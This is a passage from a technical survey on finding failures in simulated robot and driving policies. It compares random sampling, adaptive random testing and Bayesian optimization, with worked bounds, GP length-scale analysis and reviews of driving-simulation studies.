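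No falsifier can find more than $N$ failures in $N$ simulations, and random sampling finds $pN$ on average. The gain in failures found therefore cannot exceed

$$\frac{N}{pN} = \frac{1}{p}$$

The same ceiling applies to the number of tests needed to find the first failure, because every search needs at least one test. The ceiling is 182 for the car and about 26 for the pole-balancing controller that failed in 38 of 1,000 random settings. For the four vision-language-action models that Kanwal and colleagues tested, it ranges from 2.8 for the best model to 1.05 for the worst. If a paper reported five times as many failures as random sampling on any of those four models, the likely explanation would be an error or that the random baseline sampled from different ranges.

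The maximum gain over random sampling is lower when a falsifier has to find its first failure by chance. Suppose it tests the car at random until the first crash and then never chooses a passing scenario again. With a budget of 200 tests, it would find 79 failures on average against 1.1 for random sampling, which is 72 times as many instead of 182. The gain drops this much because a third of its searches would use up the whole budget without a crash. A low $p$ leaves more room for improvement, but it also gives the falsifier fewer failures to learn from.

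The ceiling holds for any simulator and any shape of failure region, but it doesn't limit other scores. Even on a policy that fails half the time, a falsifier can reach much lower margins than random sampling or find more distinct kinds of failure.

### How extra parameters change the base failure rate

Extra parameters affect random sampling only if they change $p$, the share of scenarios that end in a crash. The car senses obstacles by laser, so their colour presumably doesn't affect whether it crashes. Adding three colour parameters to the six position parameters would then raise the number of dimensions to nine without changing $p$.

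Other parameters make failures rarer. Suppose a driving policy hits a pedestrian only if the pedestrian steps out late, the road is slippery and the sun is low. If each condition holds in 20% of scenarios, independently of the others, then $p = 0.2^3 = 0.8\%$. In general, $k$ such conditions give $p = 0.2^k$:

| Conditions needed at once | Base failure rate | Expected random tests |
|---|---|---|
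| 1 | 20% | 5 |
| 2 | 4% | 25 |
| 3 | 0.8% | 125 |
| 4 | 0.16% | 625 |
| 5 | 0.032% | 3,125 |
| 6 | 0.0064% | 15,625 |

A good margin can help most when a failure requires several conditions at once. If the margin drops noticeably each time one more condition holds, a falsifier can satisfy the conditions one by one, keeping those it has already met. At about five tests per condition, five conditions take about 25 tests, compared with 3,125 for random sampling. If the margin drops only when all five hold, the falsifier can't use it to tell which conditions it has met, and does no better than random sampling.

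Independence is a convenient assumption, but real conditions often occur together. Wet roads and poor visibility do so in weather data, for example, though a tester who draws each parameter separately removes that link. Extra parameters can also raise $p$. A fourth obstacle on the car's track adds two dimensions and probably causes more crashes. The number of parameters alone is therefore a poor guide to how hard a problem is for random sampling. It is a better guide to how hard the problem is for a surrogate, which has to learn from its simulations which parameters matter.

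### Even coverage in many dimensions

Low-discrepancy sampling takes its name from discrepancy, a measure of how uneven a set of points is. The star discrepancy $D^*$ is the largest difference, over all boxes with one corner at the origin of the cube, between the share of points inside the box and the box's volume. A value of 0 would be perfectly even, and 1 is the worst possible.

*Low-discrepancy* has a formal meaning, which *Probabilistic Star Discrepancy Bounds for Lacunary Point Sets* (2014) gives as

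$$D^* \le C\,\frac{(\log N)^d}{N}$$

for the first $N$ points of the sequence, where $C$ doesn't depend on $N$. Halton sequences satisfy it. For random points, Doerr (2021), in *A Sharp Discrepancy Bound for Jittered Sampling*, gives an expected discrepancy of order $\sqrt{d/N}$. For a fixed number of parameters and enough tests, the low-discrepancy bound is far smaller, but "enough" can be an enormous number. With all constants set to 1, it drops below the random one at about 1,350 tests for two parameters and about $8 \times 10^{18}$ tests for six. For the car with 200 simulations, the low-discrepancy bound is 111, which is no information about a quantity that can't exceed 1. The random formula gives 0.17.

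If the tester fixes the number of points in advance, the exponent of $\log N$ can fall from $d$ to $d-1$. This doesn't help much. *Metrical star discrepancy bounds for lacunary subsequences of digital Kronecker-sequences* (2016) points out that $(\log N)^{d-1}/N$ rises with $N$ until $N = e^{d-1}$. That is 148 points for six parameters and 1.2 million for 15.

Mathematicians long conjectured that no point set could improve on this order. Wengiel (2026), in *Low Moments, Small Balls and Star Discrepancy*, disproved the conjecture for every dimension of three or more. For six parameters, the new exponent is 4.875 instead of 5, which lowers the bound at 200 points by about a fifth, ignoring constants. Wengiel also proved that the exponent can't fall below $d/2$, so no construction can remove the dependence on dimension.

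Points with a weak bound can still be evenly spread. At a few hundred tests, Halton points look much more even than random ones in a few dimensions, and they may still be somewhat more even in six dimensions, though the theory doesn't guarantee it. According to Doerr, the best constructions known are random when $N$ isn't very large compared with $d$.

Doerr's own result concerns jittered sampling, which mixes the two approaches. It divides every parameter's range into $m$ equal parts and puts one random point in each of the resulting $m^d$ small cubes. Its discrepancy has a lower order than that of random points only when $m$ grows faster than $d$. Even $m = 6$ would take $6^6 = 46{,}656$ simulations for the car's six parameters. Doerr suspects a small advantage below that size but has not proved it.

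If only two of the car's six parameters mattered, the effective dimension would be low and the tester would need to cover only those two evenly. Any two coordinates of a Halton sequence form a two-dimensional Halton sequence. It makes sense to give the parameters most likely to matter the smallest bases, 2 and 3, because those coordinates fill their range soonest.

### The limit without margins

Spreading tests perfectly evenly can at most halve the average number needed to find a first failure, compared with random sampling. Chen and Merkel (2008) derived this limit in *An upper bound on software testing effectiveness*, and Chen, Kuo and colleagues (2009) restate the argument in *Adaptive Random Testing*. The limit holds even when the tester knows the size, shape and orientation of the failure region, but not its location. The best strategy is then to place tests on a regular grid matched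 to the region and run them in any order.

A short calculation gives the same limit without any grid. Until the first failure, a strategy that sees only passes and failures has seen nothing but passes, so those results can't guide it. If every scenario is equally likely in advance to be a failure, each planned test has a chance $p$ of failing, and the chance that at least one of the first $n$ fails is at most $np$. Adding up the chances that the search is still running after 0, 1, 2 and more tests gives

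$$E \ge 1 + (1-p) + (1-2p) + \dots = \frac{1}{2}\left(\frac{1}{p} + 1\right)$$

when $1/p$ is a whole number. For the car, the best possible figure is about 91 tests instead of 182. The same reasoning limits the other scores. With $p = 1\%$ and 100 tests:

| Score | Random sampling | Best sampler that ignores results |
|---|---|---|
| Expected tests to first failure | 100 | 50.5 |
| Hit rate | 63% | 100% |
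| Failures found, on average | 1 | 1 |

The last row shows that spreading the tests makes the number of failures found more predictable from one search to the next but doesn't raise the average. Low-discrepancy sampling and random sampling should therefore come out about equal in a study that scores methods by failures found.

Adaptive random testing, which runs the candidate farthest from all earlier tests, comes close to the limit in favourable conditions. Chen and colleagues report that it usually needed 30–50% fewer tests than random sampling on 12 small numerical programs with deliberately inserted errors. They conclude that any further improvement requires information about where the failures are.

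Safety margins give information about where failures lie, so BO and evolutionary search can beat random testing by more than a factor of two. Testers also have some idea of where failures are likely. For example, anyone who has driven would place an obstacle in the car's path before trying one at the shoulder.

The limit of one half depends on the assumption that every scenario is equally likely to fail, which can be far from true when scenarios have many parameters. In two dimensions, a square failure region with the car's failure rate would span 7% of each parameter's range. In six dimensions, the corresponding cube would span 42%. If the cube has to fit wholly inside the scenario space, its position is quite restricted, and a single test at the exact centre would hit it with a probability of 14%, about 26 times the base failure rate, so the limit doesn't hold. Adaptive random testing would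 probably not benefit, because choosing the farthest candidate tends to push tests towards the edges.

*A Survey on Adaptive Random Testing* lists the conditions that favour the method: a low failure rate, few dimensions, and a small number of compact failure regions. In other conditions it can do worse than random sampling. Of the 73 simulation studies with numeric inputs that the survey covers, 96% included two-dimensional problems, and at most four studies tested any given number of dimensions above four. The studies therefore provide little evidence about a six-parameter driving test, and even less about a 40-parameter one. They are more relevant to robot arm tests that vary the position and angle of one object, such as those by Kanwal and colleagues.

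### Arcuri and Briand's criticism

Arcuri and Briand (2011) argue in *Adaptive random testing* that the method is of little use in most situations. They ran nearly ten trillion tests on 3,727 mutated programs, copies of working programs with small artificial errors. They say earlier studies relied on artificial simulations or on programs with unreasonably high failure rates, and counted the tests but not the time spent choosing them.

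That time grows with the square of the number of tests. With ten candidates per test, the method computes about $10N^2/2$ distances over $N$ tests, which is roughly 200,000 for 200 tests and five trillion for a million tests. A failure rate of one in a million would require a million tests on average. On a well-known exercise program that classifies triangles, random testing found failures within milliseconds, while adaptive random testing took too long to be practical. When Arcuri and Briand ignored computing time and compared hit rates for small test sets, adaptive random testing was still only slightly better than random testing.

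Meyer (2011), in *Testing insights*, rejects conclusions drawn from artificial faults because fault-injection techniques don't produce all the kinds of mistakes programmers make. The objection is reasonable, but it applies equally to the favourable results on the 12 error-seeded programs.

Biagiola, Feldt and Tonella (2024), in *Adaptive Random Testing with Q-grams*, accept the point about computing time and replace the distance calculations with a running count of the short sequences (q-grams) in earlier tests. Their method favours tests that make the collection more varied, and its computing time grows in proportion to the number of tests. On six web applications, it covered on average four times as many distinct targets as random testing and 3.5 times as many as distance-based versions. These ratios imply that the distance-based versions were only slightly better than random testing. The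 results are consistent with the limit of one half, which concerns the first failure and not the number of targets covered. It is unclear whether q-grams would help with robot scenarios, since a scenario is usually a short list of numbers and not a sequence.

The criticism about computing time mostly doesn't apply to robot policies, because computing two hundred thousand distances takes a small fraction of a second, while one driving simulation may take a minute. The criticism about high failure rates is also weaker, because learned policies do fail often. The base failure rates of the car, the pole-balancing controller and the robot arms range from 0.5% to 95%. The criticism that the gain in hit rate is small does apply, and it agrees with the theory. When failures are rare, a sampler that ignores results can raise the hit rate by a factor of 1.6 at most, and it reaches that limit only if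 its coverage is perfect.

### When cheap random tests win

Suppose a chosen test takes $c$ times as long as a random one, including the time spent choosing it. The falsifier then reaches its first failure sooner, on average, only if it needs fewer than $1/c$ times as many tests as random sampling. Samplers that ignore results can at best halve the number of tests, so for them $c$ must stay below 2, which means that choosing a test must take less time than simulating it. For a falsifier that uses margins, $c$ can be higher, but never more than $1/p$.

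With a one-minute simulation and five seconds to choose a scenario, $c$ is 1.08, and almost any saving in tests is worthwhile. With a five-millisecond simulation and one second to choose, $c$ is 201. That is above the car's ceiling of 182, so even a falsifier that always crashed the car on its first attempt would take longer than random sampling.

Böhme and Paul (2015), in *A Probabilistic Analysis of the Efficiency of Automated Software Testing*, analyse the more ambitious goal of checking a given share $x$ of all inputs. They divide the inputs into $k$ regions. Either every input in a region reveals the same error or none does, so one test per region is enough. Their ideal systematic tester never tests a region twice, while random testing often does.

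When all regions are the same size, random testing has covered a share of about $1 - e^{-n/k}$ after $n$ units of time, and the systematic tester has covered $n/(ck)$. Both reach $x$ at the same time when

$$c = \frac{-\ln(1-x)}{x}$$

This is 2.6 for 90% of inputs and 4.65 for 99%. If a systematic test takes more than that many times as long as a random test, random testing reaches the target first, even though it wastes many tests. For regions of any size, Böhme and Paul prove an approximate upper limit of $1/(e\,x(1-x))$, or 4.1 for 90% and 37 for 99%. Their simulations suggest that the real figure is much lower, since it never exceeded 7 at 99%.

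Random testing does badly when a few regions are huge and many are tiny. In a simulation with 1,000 regions, 20 of which contained errors, it found fewer than 3 of the 20 in 10,000 tests. A systematic tester could take up to 100 times as long per test and still find as many of them in the same total time. Random sampling would have the same problem with a driving policy that has one common failure and many rare ones, because it would keep finding the common one.

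Several assumptions fit robot simulation poorly. The model assumes that a test gives the same result every time. This is false for a simulator with random traffic or sensor noise, unless the tester fixes the noise as part of the scenario. The model also assumes that the systematic tester knows exactly where each region begins and ends, which no robot tester does. Böhme and Paul note that realistic methods are less effective, so they must take even less time per test to remain more efficient than random testing. However, their systematic tester picks its next region at random, without aiming at failures. They explicitly exclude methods that search for a single failing input, so their limits on $c$ don't apply to a falsifier that follows safety margins.

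Their practical proposal carries over more easily. It starts with random tests, which find new regions quickly at first but later mostly revisit old ones. It switches to the systematic method once the expected wait for a new region exceeds $c$. This combination did better than either method alone in most of the simulations. BO also starts with random tests, but the falsifiers of Ramezani and colleagues and of Yancosek and Baheri switch after a fixed number of them, regardless of what those tests find.

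## Why more scenario parameters weaken a surrogate

Random sampling needs $1/p$ tests on average to find a failure, however many parameters describe a scenario. A surrogate becomes less reliable as parameters are added, because it predicts the margin of an untried scenario from simulations of similar ones. When there are many parameters, two randomly drawn scenarios are almost never similar.

### Distances and correlations

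For one parameter rescaled to the range 0 to 1, the squared difference between two independent uniform values is 1/6 on average. Squared distances add up across parameters, so the mean squared distance between two random scenarios is $d/6$, as Xu, Wang and colleagues (2024) derive in *Standard Gaussian Process Can Be Excellent for High-Dimensional Bayesian Optimization*. If every parameter has the same length scale $\ell$, the squared-exponential kernel gives two scenarios at that distance a correlation of

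$$\exp\left(-\frac{d}{12\,\ell^2}\right)$$

| Parameters | Correlation at length scale 0.3 | Length scale that keeps the correlation at 0.16 |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.16 | 0.30 |
| 6 | 0.004 | 0.52 |
| 10 | 0.0001 | 0.67 |
| 20 | $10^{-8}$ | 0.95 |
| 40 | $10^{-16}$ | 1.34 |

A GP's predictions depend mostly on the nearest simulations. After 200 random tests, the correlation between a new scenario and the nearest tested one is typically about 0.5 with six parameters, but less than 0.001 with 20. A GP with this length scale could therefore learn something useful about the simulated car and its three obstacles, but with 20 parameters it would return its starting mean and full starting uncertainty for nearly every untried scenario.

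Hvarfner, Hellsten and Nardi (2024), in *Vanilla Bayesian Optimization Performs Great in High Dimensions*, measure this effect with the maximal information gain, the most that $n$ simulations can reveal about the margin if the GP's assumptions hold:

$$\gamma_n = \max_{x_1,\dots,x_n} \frac{1}{2}\log\left|I + \frac{K}{\sigma_\varepsilon^2}\right|$$

Here $K$ is the matrix of kernel values among the $n$ scenarios and $\sigma_\varepsilon^2$ is the noise variance. When no two scenarios are correlated, each simulation gives information about only one scenario and adds the same amount to $\gamma_n$, so $\gamma_n$ grows linearly. With a length scale of 0.5, $\gamma_n$ visibly departs from linear growth after about 3,000 simulations when there are 18 parameters, but still has not done so after 5,000 when there are 24.

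### The GP-UCB bound

The same quantity appears in the best-known guarantee for BO, which Srinivas and colleagues proved in 2010 for GP-UCB. This is the lower-confidence-bound rule, stated for maximizing a function, with a weight $\beta$ that grows slowly. Regret is the gap between the margin of a simulated scenario and the lowest margin anywhere in the box. Leaving out constants and slowly growing factors, the total regret over $T$ simulations is at most $\sqrt{T\gamma_T}$, and for the squared-exponential kernel $\gamma_T$ is of order $(\log T)^{d+1}$. The average regret per simulation is then at most

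$$\sqrt{\frac{(\log T)^{d+1}}{T}}$$

With enough simulations, this bound approaches zero for any number of parameters. With all constants set to 1, it drops below 1 after about 93 simulations for two parameters, two billion for six and $4 \times 10^{41}$ for 20. After 200 simulations of the car, the bound is about 24 standard deviations of the margin, which is too large to guarantee anything.

A weak upper bound doesn't mean that BO does badly. The bound covers every function that is plausible under the GP, and its hidden constants depend on the length scales. However, *We Still Don't Understand High-Dimensional Bayesian Optimization* (Doumont, Fan and colleagues, 2025) cites two studies in which simple versions of BO did worse than random search on problems with more than 10 parameters.

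### Fitting the length scales

A GP usually has one length scale per parameter, so each extra parameter adds another value to estimate and also spreads the samples farther apart. Some testers respond by running more warm-up simulations. Ramezani and colleagues run 80 for 40 parameters, which is 8% of their budget of 1,000 simulations but would be 40% of a budget of 200.

The warm-up doesn't have to grow with the number of parameters. Hvarfner and colleagues start with 30 simulations even for a problem with 6,392 parameters. The GP then has far fewer results than length scales to estimate, so its estimates depend heavily on the developer's prior assumptions.

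In *Understanding High-Dimensional Bayesian Optimization*, Papenmeier, Poloczek and Nardi (2025) estimated length scales for artificial functions whose true length scale was 1. When they chose length scales only to fit the data, the estimates varied much more between repetitions with 50 parameters than with 10. Adding a common prior that favours length scales near 1/3 reduced the variation but biased the estimates. With 50 parameters, they stayed near 1/3 even after 1,000 observations.

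The fitting can also fail to start. Software normally starts from a default length scale and adjusts it by following the gradient of the likelihood, the probability of the observed margins. If all correlations are practically zero, a small change in the length scale has practically no effect on the likelihood, so the gradient vanishes and the default stays in place. Xu and colleagues trained GPs on 500 random points from two test functions, with 20 repetitions. Starting from a length scale of 0.5, the squared-exponential kernel worked well with 50 and 100 parameters but failed from 200 upwards. The Matérn kernel, whose correlation falls more slowly with distance, did not fail until 400. With a starting value of $\sqrt{d}$, neither kernel failed at any size up to 600.

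### Edges and flat acquisition functions

Adding parameters also puts more of the box's volume near its edges. The share within 0.05 of an edge is 19% for two parameters, 47% for six and 88% for 20. *BOCK* (Oh, Gavves and Welling, 2018) blames many of BO's problems on this, because a search that covered the volume evenly would spend nearly all its time at the boundary when there are many parameters. Random sampling lands near the edges just as often, but BO is at particular risk because it tends to test the ends of the ranges. The car's box has only 64 corners, but a 20-parameter box has about a million, and at short length scales a test at one corner gives no information about the others.

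Hvarfner and colleagues dispute that expected improvement has this weakness. They consider a GP whose observations are all uncorrelated and a candidate that correlates with at most one of them. Let $\Delta$ be how far the lowest margin so far lies below the GP's mean, in standard deviations. They prove that the scenario with the highest expected improvement has a correlation $\rho$ with the best scenario so far that satisfies

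$$\rho\,\sqrt{\frac{1+\rho}{1-\rho}} \ge \Delta$$

For $\Delta = 1$, $\rho$ must be at least 0.54. With a length scale of 0.3, this puts the next simulation within 0.33 of the best one so far, while two random scenarios in 20 dimensions are about 1.8 apart. The falsifier therefore searches only the part of the box near its best result.

The lower-confidence-bound rule behaves similarly under the same assumptions. Its preferred correlation is $\Delta/\sqrt{\Delta^2 + \beta^2}$, which for $\Delta = 1$ is 0.71 with $\beta = 1$ and 0.24 with $\beta = 4$, so the rule searches far away only when $\beta$ is large. Hvarfner and colleagues acknowledge that edge-seeking can still occur for another reason. If the GP gives some parameters very long length scales, its predictions barely depend on their values, and the search may set them anywhere, including at the ends of their ranges.

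These results assume that the falsifier finds the best scenario under its acquisition function, which also becomes harder as parameters are added. Scoring 5,000 candidates is equivalent to scoring a grid with 71 values per parameter in two dimensions, about four in six dimensions and 1.5 in 20. A gradient method can improve the best candidates, but far from any simulated scenario the GP's predictions are constant, so the acquisition function has no slope to follow.

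Papenmeier and colleagues tested BO on functions with 100 parameters. When the surrogate's length scales were short, the gradient method didn't move the random candidates, so BO ran one of them unchanged and the search spread out like random sampling. Adding candidates near the best points found so far turned BO into a local search. On two robot-walking problems with 888 and 6,392 parameters, BO with the default starting length scale also explored just as random sampling did.

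### The case for standard Bayesian optimization

Hvarfner and colleagues argue that these failures come from assuming short length scales, not from the number of parameters. Distances grow with $\sqrt{d}$, so they let the length scales grow at the same rate. Their prior distribution for each length scale is

$$\log \ell_i \sim \mathcal{N}\left(\sqrt{2} + \tfrac{1}{2}\log d,\; 3\right)$$

where 3 is the variance. The most likely length scale under this prior is $0.205\sqrt{d}$, or 0.50 for six parameters and 0.92 for 20. Two scenarios at the mean squared distance then have a correlation of about 0.14 for any number of parameters. The price is an assumption about the margin. With a length scale of 0.92, moving one parameter across its whole range leaves a correlation of 0.55, so the GP expects no single parameter to change the margin completely. The data can still shorten the length scales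 of parameters that matter more.

They compared standard BO using the new prior with CMA-ES and methods built for many parameters. The five test problems were designing a light car body (124 parameters), tuning two statistical models (180 and 388) and setting the weights of walking policies for a simulated four-legged robot and a humanoid (888 and 6,392). Each method had 20 runs, except one slow method, which had ten. Standard BO with the new prior came first on three problems, including the humanoid, but other methods beat it on the car body and the four-legged robot.

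Xu and colleagues reached a similar conclusion with a simpler change. They kept a broad prior and started the fit at $\ell = \sqrt{d}$. With this change, standard BO did about as well as the best specialized methods on 11 problems with 30 to 388 parameters, each run ten times. With the default starting value, the squared-exponential kernel worked well up to 180 parameters and poorly above that, which matches their analysis of vanishing gradients.

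Papenmeier and colleagues also obtained competitive results by starting at $\sqrt{d}/10$ and adding candidates near the best points. But on problems with around 1,000 parameters, they attribute the success to local search rather than an accurate surrogate. This is consistent with the fact that 1,000 simulations are too few to determine even the slope of the function in 6,392 directions.

Doumont, Fan and colleagues tested a simpler surrogate by replacing the GP's usual kernel with a linear one, which can represent only a constant slope. The plain version did very badly because the search always chose a scenario with at least one parameter at the end of its range. After they mapped the box of parameter ranges onto the surface of a sphere, which has no edges, the linear surrogate matched the best methods on problems with 60 to more than 6,000 parameters. If a linear model does as well as a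 flexible one, a search can do well on these benchmarks by finding a good direction and following it.

The most recent comparison, *BO-Arena* (Doumont, Christie and colleagues, 2026), ran six specialized or standard methods on the same five problems plus a 60-parameter path-planning task. Each method had 20 runs, most with 1,000 simulations. The ranking was nearly the same on every problem, and there was no convincing evidence that any surrogate more complex than a standard GP does better. However, on each of three artificial functions with 100 parameters, a different method won by a wide margin. *BO-Arena* also found that several recent papers compared their methods with weak or faulty versions of standard BO. The claim that standard BO can't handle more than about 20 parameters is therefore out of date, but results still depend a good deal on the choice of test problem.

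### How failure search differs

None of these experiments searched for policy failures. In the walking problems, BO adjusted the policy's weights to make the robot walk better, whereas a falsifier keeps the policy fixed and adjusts the scenario.

Hvarfner and colleagues don't list random sampling among the competitors, so their results show that standard BO can match other optimizers, but not how many simulations it saves a tester. They also count steady improvement as success, as when a walking policy gets better over 1,000 simulations, whereas a falsifier has found no failure if its margin falls steadily but never goes below zero.

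The shape of the function matters more than either point. Long length scales suit a function that changes gradually across the whole box. Ramezani and colleagues mention margins that jump or stay flat as a difficulty in falsification, and these are a problem for a GP in any number of dimensions. A function that varies quickly is also a problem. Papenmeier and colleagues ran BO on a two-parameter function with a length scale of 0.025, gave the GP the correct length scale, and still missed the global optimum in 100 evaluations. A prior that favours long length scales would smooth over the places where the car switches from one side of an obstacle to the other, and crashes are likely there.

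The popular benchmarks may also be easier than their number of parameters suggests. Papenmeier and colleagues counted a parameter as secondary if most of the best points that BO found put it at an end of its range. By this measure, only about 31 of the car body's 124 parameters and 69 of the 180 in one of the tuning problems were dominant. A secondary parameter can still matter, but a GP can learn such a trend from a few evaluations. The same may be partly true of failure search, since Ramezani and colleagues note that extreme input values cause failures in many falsification benchmarks.

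Driving tests usually have far fewer parameters than these benchmarks. The closest comparison is the four control tasks, with 12 to 32 parameters, on which Hvarfner and colleagues tested their prior. On all four, it did at least as well as the older default, a prior with short length scales. Using it takes no extra effort, so a tester who runs BO on more than about ten parameters has little reason to keep the older default. If a study used that default and found BO no better than random sampling, the result may reflect a poor setting rather than a limit of BO.

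### Trust regions, embeddings and structured kernels

Specialized methods make the problem smaller, and each relies on an assumption about the margin.

Trust regions, such as TuRBO's box around the best scenario so far, bring scenarios closer together. Inside a box with side $L$, the mean squared distance between scenarios is $L^2 d/6$. For 20 parameters and a length scale of 0.3, the correlation rises from $10^{-8}$ to 0.05 when $L = 0.4$, and to 0.48 when $L = 0.2$. But even the larger box covers only a hundred-millionth of the scenario space. The method relies on margins falling towards a failure from wherever the box starts, or on restarts eventually placing a box where they do.

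Tang and Paulson (2026) point out in *Rethinking Trust Region Bayesian Optimization in High Dimensions* that a trust region alone doesn't solve the problem of large distances between scenarios. With a length scale of 0.5 and a box side $L$ of 0.4 or 0.8, the GP models scenarios as almost independent when there are 40 or more parameters. In much smaller boxes, the same length scale is too long, and the GP misses local detail. They therefore make the length scale proportional to $L\sqrt{d}$. On artificial functions with 50 and 100 parameters and on the path-planning task, with ten runs per method, this version did better than both ordinary trust regions and standard BO with the $\sqrt{d}$ prior.

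In contrast, adding trust regions to standard BO made no difference in the *BO-Arena* experiments. The disagreement is smaller than it looks, because those experiments didn't adjust the length scale to the size of the box, and Tang and Paulson also saw little benefit without that adjustment. They refitted the GP only every ten simulations, though, which may have weakened the standard version. Ramezani and colleagues chose trust regions for falsification mainly because the method needs no prior knowledge from the tester, and they report an advantage on hard benchmarks.

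A random embedding searches a few artificial coordinates instead of all the parameters. The falsifier draws a random matrix $A$ with $d$ rows and, say, four columns, runs BO on four numbers $z$, and simulates the scenario $x = Az$. This assumes the margin changes along only a few directions in parameter space. If $Az$ falls outside the allowed ranges, the simplest version moves it to the nearest limit, which puts many simulations at the edges of those ranges.

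A later version, HeSBO, avoids this by making each parameter a copy of one coordinate, sometimes with the sign reversed. Parameters that share a coordinate cannot vary independently. With ten coordinates and three important parameters, at least two of the three have a 28% chance of sharing one. If the positions of two obstacles share a coordinate, the search may be unable to reach a crash that requires the first obstacle on the left and the second at some unrelated position. Ramezani and colleagues add that nobody knows in advance how many coordinates a falsification problem needs.

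Sparse kernels keep all the parameters but assume that only a few matter. SAASBO, the main example, uses a prior that gives most parameters almost no influence unless the data show otherwise. On artificial functions where only four or six parameters had any effect, Hvarfner and colleagues found SAASBO the best method overall, with standard BO second. SAASBO is slow because it averages over many possible sets of length scales. Late in the 388-parameter problem, one fit took more than five minutes on four processors, longer than many driving simulations take.

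Additive kernels assume that the margin is a sum of functions, each of which depends on a small group of parameters. The GP can then learn each function separately in a few dimensions. The car's margin doesn't have this form because it is the smallest of several distances, and the first obstacle changes the car's path to the second. Choosing the groups is also difficult. Xu and colleagues describe work in which groups learned from limited data misled the search, and random groups did better.

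According to *GRAPE* (2026), which proposes another method for many parameters, embeddings and sparse models can lose their advantage when their assumptions are wrong or the important parameters are unknown. Hvarfner and colleagues likewise recommend these methods when the tester has reason to believe the assumptions, not just to get the GP to work.

### Parameters that don't matter

Bergstra and Bengio made the best-known argument about effective dimension in *Random Search for Hyper-Parameter Optimization*, a 2012 paper on tuning learning algorithms. Usually only a few settings matter, and nobody knows beforehand which ones, so a grid wastes most of its tests. If only two of the car's six parameters affected the outcome, a two-value grid of 64 tests would try just four combinations of those two, 16 times each. Sixty-four random tests would try 64 different values of each important parameter.

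This is an advantage only over grids, since irrelevant parameters leave the base failure rate unchanged.

Irrelevant parameters weaken a surrogate until it learns that they have little effect. Suppose only 2 of 20 parameters matter, but the GP gives all 20 a length scale of 0.3. The correlation between two scenarios at the mean squared distance is then $10^{-8}$, the same as if all 20 mattered. If the GP learns a length scale of 10 for the other 18, the correlation rises to almost 0.16, and the problem is effectively two-dimensional.

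To learn this, the GP needs simulations that agree on the important parameters and differ on the rest. 200 random tests form 19,900 pairs. If two parameters matter, about 720 pairs agree to within 0.1 on both. If four matter, about 26 pairs agree on all four, and if six matter, only one pair agrees on all six. The number of important parameters therefore limits learning more than the number of irrelevant ones, though these counts are a rough guide because the fitting also uses more distant pairs.

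Standard BO quickly found the four or six active parameters in Hvarfner and colleagues' artificial functions. After 250 simulations in the 388-parameter tuning problem, the GP still hadn't consistently identified the three parameters known to be especially influential, although the search went well.

A surrogate is therefore most likely to beat random sampling when few parameters matter, failures are rare and the margin shrinks gradually towards them. Irrelevant parameters slow the surrogate down, but a tester can avoid this by leaving out those that clearly have no effect, such as the colour of the car's obstacles. When many parameters matter, random sampling usually does poorly too, because failures that need several conditions are rare, but a few hundred simulations may be too few for a GP to do better.

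## Experiments on driving policies

Demonstrating a car's safety on public roads would take hundreds of millions of miles, according to estimates cited in *Generating Adversarial Self-Driving Scenarios in High-Fidelity Simulators*. Driving that far would take decades at projected fleet sizes. Simulation is quicker, and researchers have used surrogate models to choose which scenarios to simulate since at least 2019.

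Few of these studies run random sampling with the same budget as BO. Some compare BO with a full grid, and others make no comparison. But if a study reports how many scenarios fail, we can calculate the missing baseline from the formulas for random sampling.

### Three to six parameters

*Identification of Test Cases for Automated Driving Systems Using Bayesian Optimization* (Gangopadhyay, Khastgir and colleagues, 2019) simulates a car approaching a pedestrian who steps out from behind parked vehicles. Four parameters define each test: the car's speed (40–60 km/h), the pedestrian's speed (5–20 km/h), the crossing angle (0–10 degrees) and the car's braking deceleration (3–6 m/s²). A test fails if the car enters a 5-metre safety zone around the pedestrian. Bayesian optimization with expected improvement found several failures in IPG CarMaker, a commercial driving simulator. The search plotted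 in the paper used 22 simulations.

This experiment had no random baseline and no repeated searches, so it shows only that BO can find failures. Random sampling probably would have found some too. At one failing combination of car speed, angle and braking, failures occur at pedestrian speeds from 15.7 to 19.8 km/h, 28% of the allowed range. That combination has the weakest braking, so the overall failure rate is probably lower. But even if it were 10%, 22 random tests would include at least one failure about 90% of the time.

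A single failure is of limited use to a developer, so Gangopadhyay and colleagues extended the method to find several. After each failure, the falsifier searches in both directions along every parameter for the nearest scenarios with a margin of exactly zero. It does this by running BO on the square of the margin, which is lowest where the margin is zero. It then removes the box they enclose from the scenario space and searches the rest. With four parameters, each new failure requires eight boundary searches.

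The adaptive search found no failures with braking above 5 m/s², and the paper concludes that harder braking is a safe strategy. That doesn't follow, because finding no failures with an adaptive search puts no simple bound on the failure rate. A car braking at 5 m/s² from 60 km/h needs about 28 metres to stop, but the simulated radar has a range of 15 metres, so at some pedestrian speed the car and the pedestrian probably still collide.

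Awasthi, Imran and colleagues (2025), in *Bayesian Optimization applied for accelerated Virtual Validation of the Autonomous Driving Function*, used the same simulator and ran enough scenarios to show the base failure rate. Their policy is a motion planner that drives on a straight two-lane highway and chooses each manoeuvre by solving an optimization problem. It fails if the car leaves the road or if the planner finds no valid plan at the start.

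The first experiment had three parameters: the speeds of the car and of the vehicle ahead, and the distance between them. The second added the car's starting position in its lane, the wind and the road friction. As a baseline, Awasthi and colleagues simulated every point of a grid, 1,331 scenarios in the first experiment and 19,800 in the second. Dividing the grid's size by its number of failures gives the average number of tests that random sampling would need:

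| Parameters | Failure | Share of the grid | Expected random tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | Car leaves the road | 4.2% | 24 |
| 3 | No valid plan | 3.9% | 26 |
| 6 | Car leaves the road | 31% | 3 |
| 6 | No valid plan | 3.6% | 28 |

Random sampling would need about 37 tests to find at least one failure of each kind with three parameters, and about 28 with six. These figures are approximate because the grid gives more weight to the ends of each range than uniform sampling would.

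In the three-parameter experiment, BO started with 15 Latin hypercube simulations and could run up to 150 in total. Awasthi and colleagues report that it needed fewer than 100 on average to find each kind of failure. They stress that this is an order of magnitude fewer than the grid, but it may still be more than random sampling needs.

The study ran four versions of Bayesian optimization (BO) ten times each. Two used Thompson sampling and found both kinds of failure in every run. The other two used probability of improvement, which runs the scenario most likely to give a worse result than any so far. One of these missed a kind of failure in five of its ten runs, and the other did so in two. Both were clearly worse than random sampling, which would miss a kind of failure in about 0.4% of runs with 150 tests each.

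The version that failed half the time used the car's largest sideways displacement as its margin. If the planner finds no valid plan, the car never moves, and the displacement stays at its starting value of 1.75 metres, well below the 3.5 metres that count as leaving the road. The GP therefore models these failures as passes with a wide margin, and a search that exploits its predictions avoids them.

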